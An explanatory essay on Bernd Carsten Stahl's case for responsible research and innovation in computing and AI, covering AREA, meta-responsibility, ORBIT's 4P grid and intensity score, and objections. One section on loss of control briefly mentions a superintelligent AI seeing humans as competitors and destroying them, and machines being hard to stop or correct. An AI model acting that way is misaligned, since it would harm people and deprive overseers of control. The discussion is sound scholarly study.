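# Bernd Carsten Stahl on responsible research and innovation for AI

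## What responsible research and innovation means, and how Stahl understands it

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is an approach to governing research that aims to align both its conduct and its results with society's needs and values. The term spread after 2010, mostly because the European Union wrote it into its research funding. In the EU's definition, which *RRI What CCC researchers should know* (McGinn, 2023) reproduces, researchers, citizens, policymakers, businesses and charities work together throughout the research process. McGinn also remarks that almost all scientists and engineers already believe their work is responsible. It is harder to explain what would make it so.

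Bernd Carsten Stahl helped bring this approach to computing. He received his doctorate from Witten/Herdecke in Germany in 2002, directed the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility at De Montfort University in Leicester from 2010 to 2022, and is now professor of critical research in technology at the University of Nottingham. He works on computer ethics and critical information systems research, which studies how organisations use computers and who gains or loses power when they do. He is also a director of ORBIT, a non-profit company that promotes RRI in computing, and he worked on ethics in the Human Brain Project, a large EU neuroscience and computing project. His later case for applying RRI to AI builds on an account of RRI he published in 2013.

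### Why funders wanted it

After the Second World War, industrial countries paid for science expecting it to improve people's lives. ORBIT's *RRI Foundation Course*, a handbook for researchers, traces RRI to the decline of that confidence through industrial accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl and public resistance to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Scholars had studied such problems for decades, for instance in technology assessment, which advises policymakers on the likely effects of new technologies. RRI added the involvement of funders, as the European Commission and national research councils in Britain and the Netherlands accepted some responsibility for the consequences of the work they paid for.

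A less familiar argument for RRI concerns benefits. Von Schomberg (2013), then an official in the Commission's research directorate, made it in a personal capacity in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*. He points out that governments check a product's safety, quality and efficacy before it reaches the market, and somebody remains liable if it does harm, but nobody has a matching responsibility for the good it is supposed to do. Sales serve as proof of benefit, and governments justify research spending by growth and jobs, whatever the technology. A state can therefore fund, test and license an invention without anyone having to explain why it is worth having.

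Von Schomberg defines RRI as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and other members of society "become mutually responsive to each other". They do so with a view to three qualities in the innovation process and its products, and he ties each of them to European law:

- **Acceptability** means complying with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes privacy, and with the EU's level of safety protection.
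- **Sustainability** means contributing to sustainable development in its economic, social and environmental senses.
- **Social desirability** means serving the more specific aims in the Treaty on European Union, such as quality of life and equality between women and men.

He turned to the treaty because people in modern societies disagree about the good life, whereas their governments have democratically agreed on the treaty's aims. The treaty works better as a source of legitimacy than as a test of whether a product is desirable, because it also lists competitiveness, full employment and technological advance itself, and it is hard to think of a product that serves none of these. ORBIT concedes that aims conflict, as when a better service requires data that threatens privacy, and suggests using the United Nations' seventeen Sustainable Development Goals as a stand-in for what counts as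 desirable. Those goals have broader backing, but they can also conflict with each other.

One of von Schomberg's examples of *irresponsible* innovation is a national system of electronic patient records in the Netherlands. The Dutch senate voted it down in 2011 because of unresolved privacy issues, after 15 years of work and €300 million of investment. The project had put off questions such as who owned the data and who was responsible for mistakes until the technology was mature and the answers were hard to build in. The system had a legitimate public purpose, and von Schomberg does not blame any one person for the outcome. He thinks consulting people earlier would have made the project more successful. That is plausible but impossible to check, and the senate might have rejected a better-prepared system too.

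### Six keys and four dimensions

Two accounts of RRI developed in parallel. The Commission's version consists of six "keys": ethics, science education, gender equality, open access to results, governance and public engagement. ORBIT's *The Six Keys of RRI* explains that the Commission used RRI as a name for policy activities it had already pursued in three successive research programmes, under the headings "Science and Society", "Science in Society" and "Science with and for Society".

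The academic version comes from Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, whose 2013 paper *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* set out four dimensions. Anticipation means thinking systematically about what the work could lead to. Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions and motives, and those of one's institution. Inclusion means bringing people from outside the research team into the discussion, and responsiveness means being able to change direction as a result. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe had already stressed the importance of responsiveness in *Responsible research and innovation* (2012). They wanted institutions to build in anticipation, reflection and deliberation so that these influence the direction of research and the policy around it, and they wanted democratic control over the purposes of research.

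The keys are topics, while the four dimensions are things to do. A project could publish openly, recruit a balanced staff, send its scientists into schools and pass its ethics review without reconsidering what it was building. A team that took the dimensions seriously could hardly avoid doing so, although it might still not publish its papers openly.

Stahl treats the two discourses as one approach. In *From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design*, Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the discourses are distinct but overlapping, and use the name RRI for both because both call for aligning research with societal needs. That is a fair description of the aim, but in his own practice Stahl leans towards the dimensions. His team in the Human Brain Project organised its work around activities derived from them, while other parts of the project handled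 open data and science education. In *Implementing responsible innovation*, Stahl, Portillo and colleagues (2024) adopt the four dimensions as their definition and describe them as compatible with von Schomberg's. They think the concept is now clear enough and that putting it into practice is more daunting.

### From the four dimensions to AREA

The version that Stahl's team used comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of Britain's largest public funders of research. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe helped the council to develop it, and EPSRC committed itself to the result in October 2013. The council preferred verbs to abstract nouns, so the four dimensions became anticipate, reflect, engage and act, or AREA. EPSRC defines the activities as follows:

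- **Anticipate:** researchers describe and analyse the impacts that might arise from their work, whether they intend them or not. These may be economic, social or environmental. The purpose is to explore possibilities that would otherwise get little discussion, and EPSRC explicitly tells researchers not to try to predict.
- **Reflect:** they consider the purposes of the research, their motivations for doing it and its potential implications. This covers the uncertainties, areas of ignorance, assumptions, framings and dilemmas involved, and the social transformations that the work may bring.
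- **Engage:** they open up these visions, impacts and questions to wider deliberation and debate, in an inclusive way.
- **Act:** they use the other three processes "to influence the direction and trajectory of the research and innovation process itself".

EPSRC's advisers thought that the new words kept the old meaning, and going by the definitions they were mostly right, since "act" is still about steering. But "act" reads as an instruction to a research team, whereas responsiveness is a property that a laboratory, a funder or a whole research system can have or lack. Responsiveness also implies that somebody outside has said something worth responding to. EPSRC does take on some of the responsibility itself. For example, it undertakes to make RRI prominent when it assesses proposals and to alert government to emerging issues. Even so, a researcher who sees the four verbs on a grant form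 will probably think first about the project, and much less about whether the funding system can change.

The everyday word "act" is also looser than the technical one. ORBIT adds to EPSRC's definition that researchers should act to inform society of the potential impact of innovations, so that people can prepare and take part. Stahl and colleagues explain in their 2021 paper that the Human Brain Project team counted as action everything that helped scientists meet their various responsibilities, including legal compliance. This work is useful, but a project can do much of it without changing course. In *Ethics Management and Responsible Research and Innovation in the Human Brain Project*, Rainey, Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that acting is the difficult part. They were confident that anticipation, reflection and engagement were taking place, but found it challenging to ensure that these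 led to anything.

### Meta-responsibility

Stahl's own contribution to the theory is to define RRI as a "higher-level responsibility or meta-responsibility". He does this in *Responsible research and innovation* (2013), a paper largely about privacy. By this he means a responsibility to "shape, maintain, develop, coordinate and align" existing and new research processes, actors and responsibilities so that the outcomes are desirable and acceptable.

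The reasoning starts from the ordinary structure of responsibility, in which somebody answers for something, usually to some authority. A driver answers to a court for an accident, and a laboratory head answers to a licensing body for the treatment of animals. Research already involves many such relationships, but they arose at different times and for different reasons, and nobody designed them to fit together.

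Suppose a university team is developing software that uses webcam images and typing patterns to estimate how attentive people are when they work from home. The ethics board checks that the volunteers have given informed consent. The funder checks that the science is sound and that the team is meeting its milestones. The data protection officer checks that the team stores the recordings lawfully and deletes them on time. They all do their jobs properly, and the project passes every check. But nobody has asked whether employers should have such a tool at all, or what employees would say about it, because asking is not part of anyone's job.

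According to ORBIT's handbook, research already has a complex network of responsibilities, and the problem is that they do not always align. Stahl's remedy is to keep the existing duties and work on the connections between them. In the example, somebody would make sure that the funder asked about purpose before awarding the money, that the team talked to employees while the design was still open, and that a worry raised in the ethics board reached the people who could act on it. Appointing another officer to handle desirability would be a weaker remedy, because that officer's remit would also be limited, and the officer would probably arrive after the funder had approved the purpose and the team had settled the design.

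Alignment can also mean dealing with duties that openly conflict. *Meta-responsibility in corporate research and innovation*, a later study by other researchers, applies the idea to companies. It uses interviews about a real corporate project to produce a "meta-responsibility map" of principles, expectations and obligations, some of which contradict one another. The map is meant to help research units manage such conflicts. This use of the concept is more modest than Stahl's and perhaps easier to carry out.

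One remaining difficulty is who should hold the meta-responsibility. Rainey and colleagues report that in the Human Brain Project the answer to "who is responsible for ethics?" was "You are!", addressed to every researcher. They saw that a duty everyone holds still needs a place where people pursue and record it, and a team called Ethics Management took on that role. But they locate responsibility itself in the quality of the project's discussions, which participants have a shared duty to keep high. The webcam team could hold excellent discussions and still release the product, so coordination may achieve little without the power to delay or redirect a project.

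The other difficulty is that an organisation could align its duties well and still serve a bad aim. Stahl's definition guards against this only with the words "desirable and acceptable", so he faces the same problem as von Schomberg of working out what those words require when people disagree. Meta-responsibility is a view about how to organise inquiry into that question, but it does not answer it.

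### Ethics review, legal compliance and risk management

RRI includes procedures that universities and companies already have, so it is understandable that people often mistake it for a new name for them. Stahl and colleagues (2024) say that ethics reviews, research integrity processes and health and safety principles all support responsible innovation, even though the people who run them seldom use the term. However, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), EPSRC's parent body, holds that responsible innovation goes beyond all of these. UKRI's *Responsible innovation* says that it goes beyond ethics, public engagement, risk and regulation.

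A research ethics board mainly protects the people and animals involved in a study. It usually judges a plan before the work begins, and says much less about how others will use the results ten years later. In the webcam example, the volunteers might be entirely safe, but the people with the most at stake are employees who never took part.

Legal compliance has a wider reach, but it depends on existing rules and on judgements that the law leaves open. Von Schomberg gives the example of biometric identification, which public swimming pools in the Netherlands could use when he was writing but which France prohibited for that purpose. He argues that lawyers can assess whether an intrusion on privacy is proportionate to its purpose only if someone has first decided how much intrusion is acceptable, which he regards as a political decision that belongs in public debate. Stahl and colleagues understand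 responsibility as more proactive than reactive, in that it commits researchers in advance to socially desirable goals and requires more than obeying the law.

Risk management comes closest to RRI, since it also looks ahead. EPSRC learned how the two differ from a funding call it prepared in 2009 for nanoscience that could capture carbon from the air. Applicants had to submit a risk register listing possible environmental, health and societal impacts. For each risk, they had to give a rating, estimate the uncertainty and name the person who would manage it. Most answers kept to the narrow scope of the form. Some applicants went further and proposed public engagement or an analysis of the technology's whole life cycle, but none of them reflected on the purposes of the research. Researchers completing a risk register look for harms the project might cause while taking its goal as given. Under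 AREA, they can also question the goal, the promised benefits and who would receive them.

Because RRI is so broad, it has no fixed standard that a project could fail, whereas an ethics board can refuse permission and a regulator can impose a fine. EPSRC's *Research integrity in healthcare technologies* states that there is no prescriptive checklist for RRI, and the council accepts that in some research detailed consideration may be premature or even unwarranted. RRI's force comes largely from funders, who can make it a condition of funding. EPSRC did this in 2018, when it made RRI training mandatory for doctoral students in a call for new training centres. Funders' support can also weaken. Stahl and colleagues observe that the Commission puts much less emphasis on RRI in Horizon Europe, its current research programme, than it did in the previous one, while support from British funders still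 seems strong.

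## A version for computing: the AREA 4P framework and ORBIT

EPSRC intended AREA for all the research it funds, but also paid for a more detailed version for information and communication technology (ICT). The work began in 2011 as a project on which Stahl worked with Marina Jirotka, now professor of human-centred computing at Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's *Framework for Responsible Research & Innovation in ICT*, the team planned to interview a cross-section of the field about ethics and then set up an observatory to collect and share good practice. The interviews informed the AREA 4P framework, and the observatory became ORBIT.

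### What the interviewees objected to

In 2012 Grace Eden, Jirotka and Stahl interviewed 67 people. Forty-eight were British academics in computer science and related fields, from doctoral students to professors. Eleven worked for funding bodies, three for companies, three for professional organisations and two for non-governmental organisations. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes. They chose to cover many branches of computing rather than a few in depth, so the study shows the range of opinion better than it shows how common each opinion was. Three company interviews are too few to support conclusions about industry.

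Many of the academics thought they were already responsible, by which they usually meant that they ran reproducible experiments, kept their laboratories safe, protected data and obtained informed consent. They still described dilemmas from their own work, such as whether a patient should be able to switch off a care robot. Many initially resisted thinking through harmful effects, but towards the end some acknowledged that nobody had ever asked them to. Grant applications required them to describe the benefits of their research but not its long-term risks, and some feared they would lose funding if they volunteered the risks.

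Jirotka, Grimpe and colleagues, in *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (2017), connect the main objections to four aspects of a project, the Four Ps:

- **Product** means the results of the research and their consequences, including misuse. Interviewees objected that nobody can predict what people will do with computing research.
- **Process** means how the team does the work. Computing moves faster than the physical sciences, and a developer can release a program and see it spread within a day, with little or no oversight.
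- **People** means those who do the research and those it affects. So many people contribute to a system, especially in open-source projects, that it is hard to say who should answer for the consequences. Computer ethicists call this the problem of many hands.
- **Purpose** means why anyone does the research at all. As technologies merge, the boundaries between systems blur, and it becomes harder to tell what a particular piece of research is for.

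The interviews support some of these more clearly than others. In their 2013 paper, Eden, Jirotka and Stahl take the points about many hands and merging technologies from earlier writing on computer ethics, and their reported findings are mostly about prediction and who counts as responsible. One interviewee does illustrate the problem of many hands, a professor of microelectronics who specified what should go on a chip and regarded how it was made as the manufacturer's responsibility. But the Four Ps are probably more useful as a list of things to examine than as a summary of what worried computer scientists.

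### Can researchers anticipate how people will use their work?

The objection about products is the most serious, because if nobody can say anything useful about future uses, the first step of AREA is impossible in computing. Interviewees gave two reasons why future uses are so hard to foresee. In fundamental research, risks become visible only when somebody uses the result in a particular setting. One robotics researcher's group had built a robot that could throw a ball six metres instead of one. The researcher thought the group was responsible for the robot's performance, but not for how others used it. In applied research, companies and users adapt a technology in ways its designers did not foresee. A professor of human-robot interaction told the interviewers "You can never predict", despite having studied how people wanted a robot to approach them and hand them things.

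Computing is particularly exposed to this problem because a computer can carry out almost any task that someone can express as logical operations. A method for recognising people in video could help rescuers find survivors or help a government track its critics.

Many interviewees went further and concluded that only people who design applications need to think about consequences. A specialist in natural language processing said that social impact was "not something I think about", because nearly all of the projects in question were basic research. That field has since produced chatbots such as ChatGPT. The exemption is also difficult to apply, because most of the computer scientists described their projects as a mixture of fundamental and applied work. Researchers and funders also acknowledged that the case for basic research rests on its possible benefits. A researcher who describes those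 benefits in a grant application is being inconsistent if they refuse to discuss harms because the future is too uncertain.

Jirotka and colleagues agree that the scepticism about prediction is appropriate but, like EPSRC, deny that anticipation requires prediction. They want researchers to explore possible futures together, starting from present experience. They add that computer scientists have done something similar for decades by producing visions, promises and hype about future technologies. Much of this happened without reflection, and it steered the field towards some futures while closing off others. Anticipation would make the habit deliberate and let other people contribute to it.

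This is a good answer to anyone who thinks RRI demands forecasts, but it explains less convincingly how a team should choose among the possibilities. Researchers can imagine any number of misuses, and to decide which ones justify changing a design, they need some idea of how likely and how serious each one is. ORBIT more or less grants this in its handbook, where it recommends extrapolating from past experience but warns that anticipation may miss the key problems of tomorrow. Extrapolating is easier for a product that resembles existing ones than for a new algorithm with no obvious application. The interviewees were therefore partly right about fundamental research, but anticipation is still worth doing there, even if researchers should expect less from it.

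Eden, Jirotka and Stahl also suggest presenting the task to engineers as a "problem space" instead of a question of responsibility. Privacy engineers already work this way when they imagine how someone could misuse personal data and then design a system that collects less of it. The suggestion is likely to appeal to computer scientists, but it helps more with harms that better design can prevent than with objections to a system's purpose.

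### The four-by-four grid

The framework pairs each of the four AREA activities with each of the Four Ps, which makes sixteen cells. Jirotka and colleagues called it AREA Plus, and ORBIT now calls it the AREA 4P framework. Each cell contains one or more questions, usually with suggested methods. The table below condenses the questions in ORBIT's *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT*.

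| | Process | Product | Purpose | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anticipate** | Is the planned method acceptable? | Will the product be socially desirable and sustainable? | Why do this research? | Have we included the right people? |
| **Reflect** | How will we review our own process? | What might the uses and misuses be, and what don't we know? | Is the research controversial? | Who benefits, who is in control, and who takes responsibility if things go wrong? |
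| **Engage** | How can we involve a wide group? | What do they think of the product? | Is the research agenda acceptable? | Who sets the priorities, and for whom are we doing this? |
| **Act** | How can the project become flexible? | What must we do to ensure social desirability? | How do we ensure that the future we imply is desirable? | Who matters? |

Suppose a hospital and a university are building a machine-learning system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. (This example is not from ORBIT.) The team might begin with the *anticipate* and *product* cell, which concerns whether the system will be socially desirable. One suggested method is to write scenarios. In one scenario, the system learns from records of which patients the nurses saw first. If patients who spoke little English used to wait too long, the system would learn to rank such patients too low. In another, managers trust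 the ranking so much that they employ fewer experienced nurses, and nobody is left to notice its mistakes.

For *reflect* and *purpose*, the team considers whether the research is controversial and what other ways there are to pursue the same goal. The hospital says it wants to prevent dangerous waits, but it may also hope to save on staff, and these aims could lead to different designs. An extra nurse at the front desk might prevent as many dangerous waits as the software.

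For *engage* and *people*, the team asks nurses and former patients who the research is for. The nurses might reply that they rarely misjudge patients on arrival and worry more about those who get worse after two hours in the waiting room. A system that ranks patients only on arrival would not help those patients.

Finally, for *act* and *process*, the team works out how to make the project flexible enough to respond. ORBIT's suggestions include agile project management (working in short cycles and changing plans often) and "recalibrating the vision of the project". The team could redesign the system to reassess patients while they wait, if the funder lets it change its milestones and there is money for another trial.

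The example suits the framework because the nurses raise a problem that the team can fix. If they said they did not want the system at all, the *act* row would give the team little help, since most of its suggestions concern training, infrastructure and incentives. ORBIT lists the strongest mechanism, stage-gating, under *reflect*. In stage-gating, an independent panel reviews a project at fixed points and advises the funder on whether and how it should change direction. The *engage* row is also thin, and its only method for purpose and people is "public engagement mechanisms". Jirotka and colleagues meant the cells as starting points for further questions and reading, and expected users to criticise and adapt the framework. That is reasonable, but it leaves much of the work to researchers who may have no experience of it.

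### The RRI Intensity Level

A small theoretical project may not need all sixteen cells. ORBIT therefore devised the RRI Intensity Level, a score from 1 to 5 for how much RRI a project needs. *RRI intensity*, a chapter that Stahl co-wrote with De Heaver, Jirotka and others, explains that the aim is to avoid both wasting public money on RRI and exposing society to innovations that nobody has considered carefully. At a low level, discussion within the research team or department may be enough. A high level may require extensive public involvement, stage-gating and perhaps contact with policymakers. The scale starts at 1 because the authors think every project needs some RRI.

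The score depends on two measures. The first is the technology readiness level, a scale that NASA developed, which runs from 1, where scientists have observed only basic principles, to 9, where a system works in its real setting. De Heaver and colleagues use the level that the project aims to reach by its end. The other measure, innovation potential, depends on how many of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals the technology affects, for better or worse, and whether researchers can put a number on the effects. ORBIT's handbook gives this table for it:

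| Goals affected | No impact | Quantified impact | Unquantified impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Two or more | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Researchers then combine innovation potential with readiness to find the RRI Intensity Level:

| Readiness level | Potential 1 | Potential 2 | Potential 3 | Potential 4 | Potential 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
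| 5 or 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The hospital system affects at least two goals, good health and reduced inequality. Suppose the project aims for readiness level 4, meaning the technology works in the laboratory, and nobody has measured the effects. Its innovation potential is 5, so its intensity level is also 5. If the team then quantifies both effects, the innovation potential and intensity level both fall to 3. At readiness level 9, when hospitals use the system routinely, the intensity level returns to 5.

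The score falls from 5 to 3 once a team has measured an effect, whatever the measurements show. The fall makes some sense, since the team has less left to find out. But even if the team discovered that the system dangerously delays treatment for one patient in fifty, the tables would recommend less RRI than before.

De Heaver and colleagues have the columns of the first table reversed, so unquantified effects give a potential of 2 or 3 and quantified effects give 4 or 5. The hospital system would then score 3 before the team measured anything and 5 afterwards. Their worked example, a tool that shows parents how many data trackers a children's game contains, scores 4 at readiness level 8 under either version, so it doesn't show the discrepancy. One can argue for more RRI where effects are unknown or where there is firm evidence of them, but a researcher needs to know which rule to follow.

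Neither version accounts for how large the effects are. ORBIT does not make this comparison, but suppose two projects are at readiness level 1 and nobody has quantified their effects. One could do grave harm to a single goal, for example by making it easier to create a dangerous virus, and the other would have mild effects on two goals. The mild project wrongly scores higher under both sets of tables, by 5 to 2 in the handbook and 2 to 1 in the chapter.

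De Heaver and colleagues do include a safeguard in the chapter. They assign level 5 to any technology that poses a "significant risk", whatever the tables would give, and mention quantum computing as an example. ORBIT has included a similar question in an online form, where it also advises users to ask colleagues from other fields whether to raise the score. However, the question concerns significant risks or benefits that the Sustainable Development Goals do not cover, such as existential risks, and a user might reasonably think that a threat to health belongs under the health goal. People who applied the safeguard sensibly would probably catch the virus project, but they would be relying on their own judgement of how grave the risk was, which the tables leave out.

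The use of readiness levels is also debatable. De Heaver and colleagues start from the dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, and hard to change later, when they are clear. They infer that mature technologies need closer attention. One could equally infer that researchers should do most of the work early, while it can still make a difference. ORBIT recommends starting early for that reason, yet under its tables most projects need the least RRI at that stage. De Heaver and colleagues acknowledge that five levels may be too few and describe the method as "as yet untested in real-world scenarios". For now, it is safer to treat the score as a prompt for discussion than as a measurement.

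### From research project to training company

ORBIT began in January 2017 as a five-year EPSRC project led by Stahl and Jirotka. They launched it publicly at the Palace of Westminster on 30 January 2018, with speakers including Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online, and Abigail Sellen of Microsoft Research. De Montfort University's *DMU and Oxford University to lead significant new technology ethics project* describes plans to offer workshops, training, online resources and help with funding proposals. ORBIT also started an open-access journal about the role of ICT in society.

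ORBIT's self-assessment tool is a questionnaire that produces a radar graph of a project's strengths and weaknesses. The version in ORBIT's handbook has eight axes: one for each of the European Commission's six keys, one for anticipation and one for reflection. Acting has no axis of its own, so a team could get a good result without having changed anything in response to what it learned.

In 2020 the project's leaders set up a non-profit company, ORBIT-RRI Ltd, to continue the work after the grant ended in early 2022. Its members are De Montfort University, the University of Oxford and three directors. According to ORBIT, any surplus from training and consultancy pays for free tools and courses.

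In 2026 the company mainly runs workshops for universities and for centres for doctoral training, which are groups of PhD students that EPSRC and other funders support. Its seven courses include one on designing ethical AI systems. It also trains companies in AI literacy, which the EU's AI Act has required of organisations since February 2025. ORBIT's *Project RRI Intensity Level* is still available as a free online tool, and users can combine the result with a self-assessment to generate an action plan.

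Much of the demand for ORBIT's training comes from EPSRC's requirements for doctoral centres. In *Responsible Research and Innovation training, built for you*, ORBIT says it aims for "a working habit, not a compliance exercise", but it also tells centre directors that the training will give them something concrete to cite in their reports to EPSRC. There is nothing wrong with that, and some students would probably never meet RRI otherwise, but it makes bookings weak evidence that researchers find the framework useful.

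The available figures on the training's reach come from ORBIT and De Montfort, one of its founding universities. De Montfort reported, in its entry for *Responsible research and innovation in the digital age* in the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, that ORBIT had trained about 1,000 doctoral students at 22 centres. On the course website Udemy, ORBIT gives an undated total of more than 6,000 academic and industrial researchers at 32 institutions. The framework has therefore spread well beyond the project that produced it. No independent evaluation of the training or the tools has come to light, and it is unknown how many of those researchers changed a project because of what they learned.

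## Stahl's argument for applying the approach to AI, and the objections

Stahl made his case for applying RRI to AI together with David Wright of the consultancy Trilateral Research. Stahl and Wright (2018) published it in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* as *Ethics and Privacy in AI and Big Data*. Journalists and policymakers were already paying a lot of attention to these technologies, and much of it concerned privacy and other ethical issues. The article's argument runs roughly as follows:

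1. Combinations of AI and big data raise ethical issues, and privacy is only one of them.
2. People need a comprehensive way to understand these issues.
3. They also need ways to address them that involve stakeholders, including civil society (charities, campaign groups and the like), so that the benefits outweigh the disadvantages.
4. RRI can provide a frame for both tasks.
5. RRI should therefore guide efforts to make these technologies socially acceptable, desirable and sustainable.

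The fourth premise is fairly modest. Human rights law or a well-designed regulator might also provide a frame, and showing that RRI is the best choice would require comparing them. Stahl and Wright use the Human Brain Project to illustrate how RRI works in practice, but RRI is much easier to apply in a publicly funded research project than in a company.

### Smart information systems

Stahl and Wright use the term "smart information systems" for arrangements of people and technology built around narrow AI, which performs particular tasks, and big data analysis. These systems also include whatever else collects the data and interacts with the outside world. The IEEE Computer Society's *Ethics and Privacy in AI and Big Data* (2022), a staff summary of the article, mentions social media and the internet of things as sources of the data.

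SHERPA, an EU project that Stahl led, adopted the term "smart information systems". One of its publications, *Understanding Ethics and Human Rights in Smart Information Systems*, explains that the researchers wanted to study the ethical, social and human rights aspects of these systems rather than a particular technology or type of data.

This broad definition makes sense because many problems come from how an organisation uses a model. In his 2021 book *Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future*, Stahl gives the example of a city that uses AI to steer tourists away from congested streets. The visitors are safer, but they have less freedom to wander, and shops in the districts that the system avoids may lose trade. A data protection officer could check how the city handles location data and approve the system without considering the shopkeepers. The example supports the second premise and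 the third, since the shopkeepers are most likely to point out the problem.

Stahl, Andreou and colleagues (2020) also provide some evidence from organisations. In *Artificial intelligence for human flourishing*, they report ten case studies from SHERPA, in fields ranging from insurance to agriculture, based on interviews with 22 people. They identified 26 ethical issues. Privacy came up in all ten cases, and security and transparency in nine. However, most of the issues, such as employment, fairness and unequal power, had less to do with the technical properties of AI than with how societies use it.

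The organisations concentrated on data protection and security, where they had legal duties and could find technical solutions. Interviewees knew about the wider policy issues but were not actively working on them. These findings give decent support to the first two premises, although 22 interviews in Europe cannot show how common the issues are. The study also found that "privacy" meant very different things in medical diagnosis and in farming. A comprehensive frame may therefore help people notice issues, but they would still have to work out the details for each application.

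### Where loss of control fits in

Stahl sorts the ethical issues of AI into three classes, which the table below condenses from his book and the article with Andreou.

| Class | Examples | Who might deal with them |
|---|---|---|
| Issues arising from machine learning | Loss of privacy, bias, opaque decisions, physical harm | Developers and organisations, with the help of existing laws and standards |
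| Living in a digital world | Disappearing jobs, concentrated power, harm to democracy, military and criminal use | Mainly governments, through policy and legislation |
| Metaphysical issues | Machine consciousness, superintelligence, the singularity, changes to human nature | Unclear, and the hardest to govern |

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities, and the singularity is the point when AI begins to improve itself in an accelerating loop. Stahl calls these issues metaphysical because they touch on the nature of reality and humanity.

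Loss of control over AI has no entry of its own. The closest entries are "loss of human decision-making" and "problems of control and use of data and systems", both in the second class, and superintelligence in the third class. The IEEE Computer Society's summary of the 2018 article explicitly lists the possibility of AI surpassing human intelligence and control, alongside malicious use.

In the book, Stahl mentioned that a superintelligent system might see humans as competitors and destroy them, but he found such speculation "not particularly enlightening". He was agnostic about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human reasoning, is possible. He doubted that current technologies could produce it and did not expect it in the coming decades, so he concluded that the metaphysical issues were not particularly urgent.

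One problem is that the classification groups loss of control with machine consciousness, which may well be a metaphysical question. Whether people can stop or correct a machine is a practical question, and a machine need not be conscious to be hard to stop. Loss of control would fit better in the first class, alongside safety and reliability, because Stahl expects developers to address the issues in that class.

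The other problem is that his judgement of urgency depends on a forecast. In 2021 he thought that progress towards AGI was "exceedingly slow". In *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems* (Stahl, 2023), he referred to "recent rapid technical progress", and what has happened since makes the earlier forecast look worse. He still described superintelligence as a strongly contested long-term concern, worth considering because it is so visible in the media and the public imagination. But the severity and likelihood of the outcome are better reasons to consider it. Researchers who practise RRI are also meant to explore possible futures without trying to predict them, so it is odd for one of its advocates to set a risk aside because he predicts that it is far off.

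Stahl and colleagues take no position on whether superintelligence is likely or even possible. They report that the metaphysical issues played no role in their case studies, but this is weak evidence about the risk, because an insurer or a farm business was unlikely to be worrying about it in 2018 or 2019. They also suggest thinking about early warning signs, or trigger points at which these issues should get more attention. That would be a sensible use of anticipation, though they do not say what the signs might be.

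Stahl also argues in the book that current AI cannot be morally responsible for anything, because human ethics comes from being vulnerable, mortal and able to feel empathy with others in the same position. He concludes that people who build autonomous vehicles cannot pass responsibility to the vehicle, and can rely on established rules of accountability and liability. This conclusion does not depend on when AGI arrives. One can also reject his account of ethics and still agree that a company should answer for what its systems do.

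### Who decides what is desirable?

RRI aims at results that society finds desirable, but people in pluralist societies disagree about what those are. Stahl concedes much of this objection. His standard is human flourishing, an idea from ancient virtue ethics that he keeps open to other moral traditions. He accepts that nobody can settle in advance what flourishing consists of, and that conflicts over values are inevitable. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, privacy campaigners and public health experts disagreed about contact-tracing apps, and both had good ethical reasons.

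Stahl replies in part that people can agree on indicators even if they cannot agree on a theory. He suggests the UN's Human Development Index, the Sustainable Development Goals and human rights. These would help rule out some uses of AI, but they would not have settled the argument about contact tracing, where both sides could appeal to human rights.

The stronger part of Stahl's reply is that governance should make room for disagreement. He cites Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, who want decisions about technology to be inclusive, open, gradual and reversible, and he agrees with them that exploring disagreement often serves this aim better than engineering a consensus. He also recommends "tentative" governance, in which institutions try something, learn from it and change course if their assumptions prove wrong.

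This works well for decisions that people can undo. A government can withdraw a contact-tracing app if too many citizens object. But a company that publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine its behaviour) cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. Before an irreversible step, somebody has to decide whose objections are serious enough to prevent it. Stahl leaves such decisions largely to democratic politics, which is reasonable, since no method of consultation could make them uncontroversial. RRI can expose a conflict early but cannot guarantee a result that everyone finds desirable.

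### Who runs the consultation?

Another weakness of consultation is that the organiser chooses the participants, the questions and the timing. A company that makes a companion chatbot could ask users what personality they would like the chatbot to have, but never ask parents or psychologists whether children should use it. The company could still truthfully report that it had consulted the public.

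Stahl himself warns that particular interests can hijack consultations and that it is often doubtful whether the participants represent anyone else. He adds that some exercises only inform people about science, when they should also let researchers listen and respond. Even a fair process may end in conflict, as public debates about nuclear energy and genetically modified organisms have shown.

Stahl recommends careful planning and a close connection with existing democratic processes. He also doubts that anyone can understand the ethical issues properly without consulting the people involved, since technical and ethical experts cannot settle them alone. This is a good argument for holding consultations, but it gives no reason to trust any particular consultation.

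A more practical safeguard is to have someone other than the developer run the process. In 2018 the British non-profit Doteveryone proposed an Office for Responsible Technology that would organise public engagement and give existing regulators technical expertise. Stahl likes the idea, although he would divide the tasks among several organisations to avoid a cumbersome bureaucracy. Such an office would face its own political pressures, and it would depend on companies for information about their systems unless the law gave it access. But a public body that publishes its methods is easier to challenge than a company's private focus group.

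### From funded projects to ecosystems

The objection about companies is harder to answer because RRI relies heavily on public funders, while the companies that build the leading AI systems can pay for them without grants. In *Responsible innovation ecosystems*, Stahl (2022) reports the related concern that AI could concentrate power until national governments and social norms can no longer constrain its biggest owners.

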